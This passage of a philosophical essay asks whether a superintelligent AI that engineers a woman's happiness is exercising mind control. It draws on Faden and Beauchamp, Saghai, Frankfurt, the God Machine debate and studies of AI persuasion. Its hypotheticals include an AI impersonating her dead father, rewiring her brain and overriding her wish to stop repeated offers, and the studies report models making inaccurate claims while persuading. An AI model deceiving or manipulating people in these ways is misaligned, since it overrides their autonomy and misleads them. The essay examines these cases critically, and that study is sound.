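Of a hundred women just like Joan, 30 would become nurses without any message. If the message puts nobody off, the mild version adds five more, the middle version 30 and the strongest 70. Perhaps the wrong grows in proportion to these numbers, which would make the strongest version fourteen times as bad as the mild one. This has some appeal, because if Joan later finds out about the message, she will want to know whether she became a nurse because of it. After the mild version, the chance that she did is only one in seven. After the middle version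 it is one in two, and after the strongest it is seven in ten, so even a message that can't fail leaves a 30% chance that she would have become a nurse anyway.

But much of Joan's complaint is the same whichever version she receives, because the AI impersonated her dead father to steer her. A forger is still a forger if his banknotes rarely fool anyone, and the AI is just as deceitful if its impersonation works on only five women in a hundred.

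Alternatively, the wrong might appear at a threshold, below which Joan is still making the decision and above which the AI is making it for her. But the AI could stay below any such threshold and send more messages. The mild version wins over one in fourteen of the women who would not otherwise have retrained. If a new message each week won over one in fourteen of those who remained, the chance of retraining would rise from 30% to about 61% in eight weeks. An AI forbidden to send the middle version could therefore get the same result as that version in two months.

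It is also unclear whether the threshold should apply to the size of the shift or to the final probability. A message that raises a chance from 95% to 100% shifts it no further than the mild version does, but it leaves no chance that Joan will choose otherwise. The fire warning is a problem either way, because it shifts the probability further than any version of the AI's message and does Joan no wrong. If strength is part of what is wrong with mind control, the probability of a choice is a poor measure of it.

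### A scale of control

The medical ethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp proposed a different scale in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai 2013) describes it as running from fully controlling influences to fully noncontrolling ones. Coercion is always controlling, while persuasion never is, because the person willingly accepts the reasons she hears. Influences that use neither threats nor reasons fall along the scale. Two thresholds separate the substantially controlling ones from the substantially noncontrolling ones, with a grey area between.

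The thresholds matter because a patient's consent must be judged either valid or invalid. In the book's chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent partly as authorising a treatment "in substantial absence of control by others". They don't require complete absence, a standard few patients with worried families could meet.

Faden and Beauchamp's test of control is whether a person can resist the influence, not how likely it is to succeed. The honest argument is certain to persuade Joan, but as persuasion it belongs at the noncontrolling end of the scale, alongside arguments that hardly ever persuade anyone. For public policy, they judge whether an influence can be resisted by how an average person would react. They acknowledged that they had not analysed what resisting involves, and Saghai tried to do so.

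Saghai, writing about nudges, argues that an influence leaves people free to choose only if it keeps their options open and they can easily resist it. He means that if they didn't want to do what the influencer wants, they could oppose the pressure without effort. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from acting on it, and neither the influence nor their circumstances may seriously weaken those abilities.

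By this test, a cafeteria that puts healthy food first in the queue is only nudging. A television advertisement that lists a drug's side effects in a monotone over pictures of butterflies is a stronger influence, because viewers can resist it, but not easily. Saghai also discusses a Montana campaign that truthfully told students that 81% of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. The campaign was a nudge, but it would not have been if the figure had been inflated, because students who expect the authorities to be truthful are less likely to question what they read.

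Joan is badly placed to resist the message. Saghai lists stress, poverty that causes stress, anxiety, fatigue and submission to a perceived authority among the conditions that weaken resistance. Joan is ill, poor and anxious about being a burden, and the tailored message seems to come from her father. The average person's reaction is no guide to hers, because anyone else would hear a stranger's voice. *Shifting the concept of nudge*, a reply to Saghai, proposes asking instead whether an influence is easily resistible from the point of view of the person it affects. That seems the only sensible way to apply the test once an AI can write each message for a single person.

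The condition "supposing she didn't want to" raises a harder problem. Saghai accepts that his test doesn't apply to people who have no preference beforehand. If Joan has never thought about beekeeping, she has no contrary wish that could lead her to resist an AI that makes her long for a hive. Saghai concludes that creating a preference where none existed isn't nudging, though it may still be permissible. An all-powerful AI could keep almost all of its influence outside the test by shaping Joan's preference on each question before she considered it. She would also have no wish to resist after the rewiring. Anyone using the test against the AI therefore has to ask what Joan wanted before the AI began to influence her.

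Saghai also denies that resistibility settles what is right, since even coercion can be justified if it prevents harm to others, and an easily resistible influence can be wrong if the influencer has no business interfering. Wertheimer (2013), in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, replied that it is then unclear how much the definition helps to separate permissible from impermissible influences. He added that a more controlling policy might do more for people's health, in which case governments would have to trade freedom against health. Joan's AI never faces that trade-off, because it always has a gentler method that works just as well.

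### A sip of water

Saghai thinks some choices, such as whether to have children or how to die, matter so much to a self-determining life that even a nudge may be too much control, while many everyday choices need no special protection. This distinction is reasonable for a government running a health campaign, but it is little help in judging an AI that influences every everyday choice at once.

One case of this kind, from *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, is an AI with a preference about when someone sips his water. The commenter who invented it supposed that drinking at the right second would be better by only 0.000000001%. A man who learned that an AI had arranged this might be baffled but would hardly feel oppressed. He would feel differently if he learned that the AI had also arranged what he had for lunch, which street he walked down, whom he sat next to and what they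 talked about. Each arrangement is trivial by itself, and he probably had no firm preference about any of them, so Saghai's test would not apply. Yet decisions like these make up a large part of anyone's life, and some have large consequences, such as whom a person marries.

The commenter attributes this to the AI having no slack in its preferences. It ranks every possible outcome above or below every other, and always acts to get the highest-ranked one. An AI with slack would not act on some differences between outcomes, either because they were too small or because they depended on a person's choice. At the other extreme, the commenter placed an "oracle", which has no preferences about the world beyond some very narrow task.

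Suppose the AI acts only when it can raise Joan's happiness by more than 0.1 on the ten-point scale. It will cure her illness, which is worth several points, but it will never interfere with her glass of water. If the cut-off were zero, it would arrange both. The AI is equally powerful and equally good at prediction in either case. With the 0.1 cut-off, it may still know to the second when she will drink, but it doesn't act on that knowledge. Slack therefore reduces how much of Joan's life the AI controls without making the AI any weaker.

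The commenter doubted that any machine could carry out the no-slack scenario exactly under known physics, but an AI that can do anything could. Whether it would do so depends on its goal. An AI that only has to raise Joan's happiness to 8 can do that in many ways and can leave most of her day up to her, but one that aims to make her as happy as possible would have a reason to interfere with every sip.

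### Arguments nobody can refuse

Some of the strongest influences on belief are innocent. One example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If someone claims to have a complete, finite list of primes, we can multiply them all together and add one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. A student who follows this can't help believing the conclusion. Nobody would call this manipulation, even though the teacher has raised the chance that she believes it to nearly 100% and the change may last for life.

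Robert Nozick was less comfortable with this kind of power. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he complained that philosophers train people to argue, and that a strong argument forces a belief on someone whether he wants it or not. He observed that the penalty for holding out is rather mild, since anyone willing to be called irrational can happily keep his old belief. Even if he had no possible answer to an argument, he might just sit there smiling. Nozick joked that perhaps philosophers need arguments that set up reverberations in the brain, so that "if the person refuses to accept the conclusion, he dies." Schmidtz quotes the passage at length in *Robert Nozick* (2002).

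Nozick also thought that forcing a person to believe something is not the best way to improve them, because "the means frustrate the end" (quoted in Reason's *Explaining Nozick*, 1982). If the AI wants Joan to think well for herself, giving her conclusions she can't refuse may be a poor method. But the AI in the thought experiment wants her to be happy, and a forced belief might make her happy as well as any other would.

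Euclid's proof differs from the deadly reverberations in the joke. The student believes the theorem because of the proof, and if the proof had contained a mistake, she might have found it. A philosopher could attach the reverberations to any claim, true or false, such as that there are infinitely many primes or that there are only six. Saghai similarly distinguishes an argument's "irresistible" force from an irresistible pressure to change one's mind. If an AI could convince anyone of anything in conversation, such conversations would be no guide to the truth, however polite and reasonable they were.

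So strong influence seems objectionable only when its strength doesn't come from the reasons. Suppose that everything there is to know about Joan and her sister makes it 60% likely that the comparison between them was unfair, and that Joan begins at 30%. An argument that takes her to 35% moves her less than the evidence warrants, and one that takes her to 60% moves her the right amount. If the AI's argument leaves her certain, the last 40 points must have come from something else, perhaps her longing to be comforted or the AI's choice to raise the subject on a bad night. The wrong depends on the gap between how far she moved and how far the reasons should have moved her.

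The gap is easiest to apply to questions that have a correct answer. But there may be no correct probability that Joan should become a nurse, since two sensible people with all the same facts could choose differently. A message that is certain to sway her is then suspicious, because the reasons alone don't settle the question, so something else must be determining her choice.

A gap of zero doesn't make the AI's influence acceptable either, since the AI could set Joan's confidence at exactly 60% by rewiring her. She can object to excessive strength as well as to the method, but getting the strength right doesn't excuse a bad method.

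### How persuasive AI systems are now

If what matters is whether the strength of an influence comes from the reasons, it helps to know what makes today's AI systems persuasive. Two large sets of experiments provide evidence on this. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

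Tailoring makes Joan's message so powerful, but giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a percentage point on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more. Models given that instruction moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. This seems like good news at first, because the models seemed to succeed by giving reasons.

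But many of the reasons were false. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, compared with 16% across all conditions. The falsehoods don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another kind of training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The most likely explanation for the lower accuracy is that models made more claims and many of the extra ones were wrong.

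Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. On a scale from 0 to 100, they moved people's views on British policies 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

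The AI's advantage again seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People's sense of whether their partner had lied also had almost nothing to do with how many of the partner's claims were false.

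This doesn't quite show that the models bypassed people's reason. The researchers mention three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, which is roughly how evidence ought to work, though people who can't check the claims will give weight to false ones too. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case much of the influence would come from how many reasons there are rather than how good they are. A large amount of text may also leave people less time to think of objections, which would make the influence harder to resist in Saghai's sense. If so, one might expect opinions formed this way to fade faster than those formed by talking to a human, but they did not.

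These effects are far weaker than influence that nobody can avoid. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. About half of the opponents still did not support the policy. All of them had volunteered for the study, and they could leave after two exchanges. The changes were also narrow, because each conversation concerned a single policy or charity. Most of the effect wore off too. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

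## Does it matter that success is certain?

Even the best persuader in those experiments failed with about half of the people who had opposed its view. Joan's AI never fails, and many people will feel that this certainty turns help into control. To test this, suppose a random fault in the AI's equipment ruins one in every hundred night-time rewirings. Joan's chance of waking up at 8 drops from 100% to 99%, but she has no more say than before, because nothing she does affects whether the fault occurs.

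Now suppose that the AI puts a cure for Joan's illness on her bedside table, knowing for certain that she will take it. If she didn't, the AI would leave her as she was. This plan is sure to work, yet the decision still seems to be hers. Since lowering the success rate doesn't necessarily give Joan more power, and she can be in control even when success is certain, it must matter where the certainty comes from.

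### Three sources of certainty

The AI with the bedside cure relies on foresight. People sometimes slide from "the AI knows that she will take the cure" to "she has to take the cure", but this doesn't follow. If a friend knows that Joan has two cats, then Joan has two cats, and still nobody made her get them. Had she been going to refuse the cure, the AI would have foreseen a refusal. (An AI that used its foresight to pick the circumstances in which she would say yes is harder to defend, since its plan would then be among the causes of her answer.)

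An AI can also be certain that Joan will be happy because it would make her happy whatever she chose. It doesn't need to predict her choice. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, by turning the heating up when the room cools and down when it warms. An AI could treat Joan's happiness the same way, waiting to see what she did and then doing whatever was still needed to make her happy.

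Finally, an AI might become certain of success by repeating its offer to help Joan whenever she refuses. She is free to refuse every time, but each time there is some chance that she accepts. With enough offers, the chance that she accepts at least once approaches 100%, although the AI never determines any single answer.

Line 1 of the argument is true only if the AI is guaranteed to succeed whatever Joan does. If the AI relied on foresight, Joan could still stay at 4 by leaving the cure on the table, and if it relied on repeated offers, she could refuse them all. So the argument doesn't apply to an AI that never fails but could.

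### A million dollars either way

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay on how a much more powerful mind could help people without harming them, gives an example of what people lose when an outcome is guaranteed whatever they do. An AI wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that she will earn $999,750 herself, so it gives her $250, and she goes on to earn the rest. If it had foreseen that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million.

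Yudkowsky uses a dialogue to compare two views of how much of this is her own doing. One is that she made 99.975% of the money and the AI contributed 0.025%. The other is that her attempt to influence her future was an illusion, because she would have had $1,000,000 even if she had slacked off completely.

A second AI might give her $1,000,000 and leave her to earn $999,750 on top, for a total of $1,999,750. On the steering view, this AI has interfered with her life less than the AI that topped up her earnings, even though it gave her 4,000 times as much, because her total still depends on what she earns.

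| She earns | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The top-up leaves her with $1,000,000 or her earnings, whichever is larger, while the flat gift leaves her with $1,000,000 plus her earnings. Each extra dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total under the flat gift, but under the top-up it adds nothing until she has earned $1,000,000, because the AI gives her one dollar less. Welfare benefits that fall by a dollar for every dollar of wages work in the same way as the top-up.

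Defenders of the accounting view can reply that the AI had already handed over $250 and left, so she would have ended up with $250 if she had stayed in bed. Defenders of the steering view respond with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about decisions. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take the $1,000 beside it. People who take only the closed box treat the predictor's earlier act as depending on their present decision. By the same reasoning, if she had decided to stay in bed, the AI would already have given her $1,000,000.

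Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's Problem, but Joan's case doesn't depend on it, because her AI never leaves. It could wait until the end of the year, see what she had earned and then make up the shortfall. In that case, even a firm believer in the accounting view would have to agree that staying in bed would cost her nothing. The two views also answer different questions. Joan earned nearly all of the money, even though earning it made no difference to how much she ended up with.

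### The reasons behind the $250

The accounting view's best objection, raised later in the dialogue, is that the steering view makes the recipient's values depend on the AI's exact reasoning as well as on its acts and their results. Nobody would feel steered if the AI had only $250 to give, or if it had chosen the sum without predicting the result in such detail. But the steering view would object even to the flat million if the AI gave it because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750. So two AIs could give her the same sum on the same day, with the same results, and she would welcome one gift and resent the other. It is hard to see how even a well-meaning AI could help someone with such values.

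Yudkowsky answers that people are sometimes entitled to care how a result comes about. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care how it happened or whether he or the AI did it. But if a person wants to make a million dollars by her own efforts, how she gets the money is part of what she values, and he sees no reason to give up a value because it is complicated. He also notes that the AI's reasoning and its act are less separate than the objection assumes, since an AI that wasn't trying to bring her up to $1,000,000 would be unlikely to choose exactly $250.

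A commenter on the essay suggested, more simply, that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. That is a fact about the AI's policy, so nobody has to inspect its thoughts. Described this way, the preference is quite ordinary. Suppose a student writes a good essay and passes, then learns that the examiner would have passed her for a blank page. Her essay and her mark are as good as before, but few people would call her unreasonable for minding.

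A pass is supposed to depend on the quality of the work, but not everything good has to depend on what a person does. If Joan's illness goes away, she will hardly mind that it would have gone away whatever she did. The top-up spoils only the parts of happiness that consist in having achieved something. Suppose keeping bees would by itself raise Joan's happiness from 4 to 5. An AI that holds her at exactly 8 would then add 3 points instead of 4, so the bees would make her no happier. An AI that always added 4 points would let the bees take her to 9, but it would also let a feud with her neighbours lower her to 6, which would break the stipulation that the AI never fails.

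Yudkowsky separates this loss from the more familiar risk that people who believe help will always come may stop trying. He mentions children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, some of whom never grow strong. An AI could avoid this problem by hiding its guarantee, but he thinks a person can reasonably want to steer her own life and not merely believe that she does. He suggested giving the world better rules, stable enough for people to plan around, and then not meddling further.

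The flat gift doesn't completely guarantee that she ends up with a million either, because she could burn the money. To guarantee that, the AI would have to keep another million ready to replace it. It would probably never need to do so, since people rarely burn their savings. This makes the guarantee look much less sinister, and a well-known argument in the philosophy of free will supports that impression.

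### A guarantee that nobody has to enforce

Most philosophers once assumed that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that this principle is false. In his first example, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone demands that he do it, with a threat so terrible that any reasonable person would give in. If Jones is so terrified that he forgets his decision and acts from fear, he isn't responsible for the act. But if he acts on his original reasons and the threat plays no part, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been without it, even though he would have given in anyway.

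A critic could say that this Jones still had a choice, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt changed the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but would rather not intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and if he sees that Jones will choose something else, he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to leave him no alternative. Jones decides to perform the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Black played no part in what he did. Frankfurt concludes that Jones deserves exactly the same praise or blame as he would have without Black. Frankfurt adds that a machine, or even natural forces, could replace Black.

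Black guarantees the outcome whatever you do, so his case bears on the argument about Joan. Suppose she begins to think about her sister and works out for herself that the comparison was never fair. The AI watches and does nothing. It would have rewired her if she had been about to give up, but she gets to 8 unaided. She would have been happy whatever she did, and according to line 4 of the argument, settling someone's state of mind whatever they choose is controlling their mind. Yet nobody controlled Joan's mind, because being ready to control someone is different from controlling them. So if "settling" includes being ready, line 4 is false even for beliefs, which the painkiller example did not show.

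This doesn't clear the AI in the four cases, because it acts in all of them. In the case of the honest argument, the AI might also have planned to rewire Joan if she disagreed. Without that plan, the evening would have gone exactly the same way, so by Frankfurt's reasoning the plan makes no difference to how she came to agree. But we can't remove the AI's wish to make her happy in the same way, since that wish is why it chose this argument and this evening. Frankfurt's case therefore shows at most that the guarantee is harmless, and whether the help is harmless still depends on what the AI did and why.

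Frankfurt proposed replacing the old principle with the claim that a person isn't responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. Joan agrees with the honest argument because she has checked it and found it sound, which would explain her agreement even without the AI. So she doesn't agree only because she could not have done otherwise. After the rewiring, though, her good mood has no explanation except the rewiring.

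*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply from critics, known as the "flicker of freedom", that Black leaves Jones some freedom. Black has to detect some early sign of what Jones is going to decide, perhaps a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have avoided giving that sign, so he had at least a slight alternative. Frankfurt allows that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black steps in. This might matter a good deal in Joan's case. Even if she is going to be happy either way, it is still partly up to her whether she becomes happy by thinking or by having her brain altered, and she could care about that more than about the extra points.

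Other critics think the whole strategy fails. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that stories like the one about Black give anybody who starts from the common-sense principle no good reason to abandon it. The paper is by a compatibilist, someone who thinks people can be free even if prior causes determine everything they do, and Frankfurt's conclusion would be convenient for a compatibilist. By contrast, *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that even someone who thinks determinism would destroy responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control.

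That last claim is a reason not to conclude too much from Frankfurt's case. He was writing about praise and blame, and we are not asking whether Joan is to blame for cheering up. Jones may be fully responsible for what he did and still have lost something once Black was ready to make him do it.

### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagined giving all of humanity a guardian like Black. Their God Machine is a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter anyone's mental states within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent very serious wrongs, such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided on it, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft, because its inventors think that interfering with freedom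 is bad in itself and justified only to prevent a greater evil. Savulescu and Persson want to find out whether there is a good reason for the horror that most people feel at the idea of such a machine, though they don't expect anyone to build it.

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) rely on Frankfurt to explain why the machine is compatible with virtue. They describe a mechanism in the brain that would force you to choose the right thing if you were about to choose the wrong one. If you choose rightly for good reasons and the mechanism never switches on, you deserve as much praise as someone without it.

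That argument is persuasive when applied to most people, but it leaves out the people who are the reason anyone would want the machine. Suppose that in a city of a million, 50 people would otherwise decide on a murder, a rape or an act of torture this year. The machine does nothing to the other 999,950, so they are in Jones's position. It changes the minds of the 50 without their knowledge, which is mind control by any definition. All the good the machine does comes from those 50 interventions, and an argument about idle mechanisms can't justify them.

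Persson and Savulescu seem to accept this. In *Enharrisment* (2016), their last reply to the philosopher John Harris, they say that interventions like the God Machine undermine freedom and don't count as moral enhancement, which they define as improving people's own motivation to do right.

### The freedom to fall

Harris (2010) raised the basic objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, before the God Machine appeared. He takes it from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made mankind "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that God could have made falling impossible, but even God couldn't have done that and left people free. He holds that "there is no virtue in doing what you must," because if we can't choose badly, we don't choose good either.

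Frankfurt's case answers the part about virtue reasonably well. Someone who has never wanted to hurt anybody is kind because she cares about people, not because she must be, and she would behave the same way if every guardian machine broke down.

The part about freedom is harder to answer. In his book *How to Be Good*, Harris compared the situation to sitting in a room that you don't know is locked. You aren't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that if you want to stay, you stay freely, since the lock doesn't affect your deliberation. They add a version in which you could try the door but don't bother, because you want to stay anyway. They say it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on a lock that you freely chose not to check.

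Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, draws on John Locke's seventeenth-century example of a man who stays in a locked room voluntarily but isn't at liberty to leave. Harris then gives examples of people who lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. The authorities secretly cancel someone's passport, and that person never travels. A seriously ill woman hoards painkillers so that she can end her life if things become unbearable. The God Machine swaps them for sugar pills, and she dies naturally without having touched them. In another example, the machine deletes Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he never again has occasion to speak it. Harris thinks each of these people is wronged, whether or not they find out.

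Both sides seem to be right about different things. "He stays freely" describes what the man does, and "he is free to leave" describes what else he could do, so the first can be true and the second false. Harris's examples show that people value having options as well as the acts they perform, but the examples aren't equally good. The ill woman was using her pills, in a sense, because knowing about them made each day easier to bear. A householder whose insurer secretly cancels his policy has likewise lost his protection, even if the house never burns down. In the example of the forgotten Italian, the damage to Harris's mind may trouble us more than the missing option.

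Under a whatever-you-do guarantee, Joan loses the option of being less happy than 8. Hardly anybody keeps unhappiness in reserve the way the woman kept her pills, but some particular kinds of unhappiness are different. If Joan's closest friend died, she would probably want to be miserable at the funeral, and an AI that held her at 8 throughout would take away an option she was about to use. The objection is weaker if the AI fixes only her overall happiness across a year or a lifetime, because it could then let her grieve and make up the difference later.

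Persson and Savulescu's main defence of the God Machine is that it would leave no victims. Harris objected that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. They reply that people could still learn from tax evasion, and that some lessons aren't worth the suffering they require. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple's cruelty to their small daughter and asks why anybody should have to know good and evil if it takes such suffering. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their view that the absence of people suffering from serious crimes would outweigh any loss of freedom. It also quotes David DeGrazia's warning against exaggerating the value of freedom, and a sceptic named Bronstein who doubts that moral perfection would be worth losing so much autonomy.

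Joan's AI can't offer this trade, because nobody gets tortured if Joan stays at 4. She is the only person who suffers much from her unhappiness, so the only excuse for overriding her wishes is paternalistic. The God Machine is also far more restrained than Joan's AI. Harris compared living under it to selling oneself into slavery, and Persson and Savulescu protested that it restricts people only slightly, much as the law does. They admitted that people can break laws and take the punishment, while nobody can disobey the machine. Joan's AI restricts her much more than slightly if it fixes how she feels every hour of the day.

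Harris also worries that the machine might reason badly. It could decide, for instance, that temptation enters through the eyes, and make all future children blind. Joan's AI never makes mistakes, so this worry doesn't apply to it directly. But Harris points out that those children wouldn't know what they were missing, and nobody would conclude from this that they had lost nothing. People who grew up under a perfect guarantee, never knowing that their happiness could depend on them, would also have lost something. It is a separate question whether the AI's unused power is itself a kind of unfreedom, as *Better living through chemistry* argues about the God Machine.

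### Certain to win, whatever the moves

Black and the God Machine are both prepared to take over a person's decision, but a guarantee doesn't require this. In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, James compared God to a chess master playing a novice. The master is sure to win because he has an answer to every move the novice could make, so he doesn't fix the novice's moves and needn't know them in advance.

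A chess master can be certain to beat a novice whatever the novice does, even though the novice chooses all his own moves. The better world could work in the same way. If Joan moved to the coast, the AI would find her a good doctor there, and if she stayed, it would find her one at home. It would respond to her choices with its own actions and never implant a choice in her mind.

However, a checkmate is a position on a board, and the argument is about minds. Suppose the master were certain that the novice would leave the table in love with chess. It would then matter a great deal how he did it. We would call him a good teacher if he let the novice discover one beautiful combination after another, but not if he drugged the novice's tea, even though success would be equally certain either way.

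The AI is also on Joan's side, unlike the novice's opponent. A closer comparison would be a master who is determined to lose to her. She chooses every move, he answers each one with something slightly worse, and she wins. Most children who have beaten a parent this way are disappointed when they find out. A novice who is certain to lose can still play well and learn something, but making her certain to win takes away the point of the game, even if nobody touches her mind or her pieces. This would be a serious objection to the AI if Joan's happiness were a kind of victory. But most of her unhappiness comes from illness and debt, and people don't usually want to earn their recovery from those.

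### A hundred free offers

The chess novice has no way of avoiding mate, but certainty by repetition leaves a person a way out, and theologians have asked whether it could reconcile freedom with guaranteed salvation for everyone. Many defenders of eternal damnation hold that not even God can ensure that everyone is saved and freely chooses to be. Reitan (2007), in *A Guarantee of Universal Salvation?*, calls this the "No Guarantee Doctrine" and argues that it is false. Thomas Talbott had claimed that a truly free person would have no motive to reject God, and so would infallibly accept. Reitan argues that anyone who rejects Talbott's claim must accept that free choice contains an element of chance, in which case God can keep offering salvation until the person accepts. Reitan and John Kronen argue at greater length in *God's Final Victory* (2011) that endless free chances make acceptance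 certain.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the chance that Joan accepts any one offer of help, and suppose that each answer is independent of the others. The chance that she refuses *n* offers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that she accepts at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.05, the chance that Joan has accepted at least once is 5% after one offer, about 40% after 10, 92% after 50 and 99.4% after 100. Of a million women like her, about 5,900 would not have accepted after 100 offers, and about 35 after 200. Even a very stubborn person, with *p* at 0.001, would have a 99.3% chance of accepting at least once in about 5,000 offers. The chance doesn't reach 100% after any finite number of offers, so a strict guarantee requires that the offers never end.

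In this scheme, a single refusal barely changes the likely outcome. If Joan says no today, there is still a 99.4% chance that she will say yes to one of the next hundred offers. But if she refuses every time, she stays at 4. Line 1 of the argument is therefore false, and the claim that this is mind control needs a different argument.

The calculation depends heavily on the answers being independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. People who refuse something often become more attached to refusing it, and if Joan's willingness fades quickly enough, even endless offers won't guarantee that she accepts. Suppose her chance of accepting starts at 5% and halves after every refusal. Then the chance that she ever accepts is a little under 10%, even if the offers go on forever. If her chance falls more slowly, to 5% divided by two, then three, then four and so on, she will accept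 eventually, but the chance that she accepts within 100 offers is only about 23%.

The 5% may also describe the group rather than each woman's chance of accepting. Perhaps 50,000 of the million women would accept any offer of help and the other 950,000 would accept none. A researcher who made one offer to each would record an acceptance rate of 5%, just as if every woman had a one-in-twenty chance, but a hundred further rounds would win over nobody else. Reitan's argument requires each person's own choice to involve chance, and he acknowledges this by limiting it to views of freedom that include a random element. People who hold such views can reasonably reply that randomness isn't all they mean by freedom. Someone whose refusals express a settled conviction may have no chance of accepting.

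Even with perfect independence, the rule for stopping looks suspicious. The AI keeps asking after every no and stops at the first yes. If Joan refuses 95% of the time, the procedure is built to end on an answer that is untypical of her. A government that repeated a referendum until it got the result it wanted could also truthfully say that every vote had been free. If each of Joan's answers counted only for the week in which she gave it, she would receive help in about five weeks out of a hundred. She ends up with permanent help because the AI treats a yes as final and a no as temporary. This would be easier to defend if accepting were what she would choose on a good day, with a clear head, but the AI is just as certain to get a yes if she accepts only on her worst days.

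Unending offers can also become a form of pressure. If the AI asks every week, Joan will hear the hundredth offer after nearly two years, and by then she may say yes just to make it stop, like the father whose daughter nagged him into buying a phone. Such pressure would raise *p* from one offer to the next, so the AI would need fewer offers. But the extra acceptances would come from exhaustion, and they wouldn't be free in the sense that Reitan's argument requires.

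An AI that wanted to avoid this could leave the offer open and stop mentioning it. The cure could sit on Joan's bedside table for years, and each morning would count as another free chance to take it. This is much better than nagging, but some people would still be bothered by having the cure there. People who have quit smoking often ask their friends not to leave cigarettes lying around, and Joan might ask the AI to take the cure away and never bring it back.

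If the AI agrees to stop offering the cure, there is a real chance that Joan will stay at 4 for the rest of her life, so its success is no longer certain. If it refuses, or takes the cure away and returns with it a year later, its success stays certain because it overrides the one choice that could have prevented it. An AI that repeats its offer can leave Joan free to turn down any particular one, but it can't guarantee that she will accept while also leaving her free to end the offers.

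## If every choice has causes, what does a deliberate planner add?

Before the AI intervened, Joan was unhappy for reasons she hadn't chosen. She may have inherited a gloomy temperament, and her mother may have praised her sister at every meal. An infection made her ill, and a factory closure made her poor. A defender of the AI can therefore argue that it takes nothing away from her, because something was always going to determine how she felt, and the AI does this better than luck did.

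As it stands, this defence would excuse too much. A murderer can't excuse himself by saying that a falling tree might have killed his victim anyway. The victim would have died either way, but only the murderer would have wronged him. Similarly, Joan might be exactly as free after the AI has shaped her as she would be if genes and luck had, and still have a complaint against the AI that she can't have against her genes. A planner could therefore matter because it makes her less free, or because it gives her someone to complain about. Philosophers have written mostly about the first possibility.

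### Determinism and freedom

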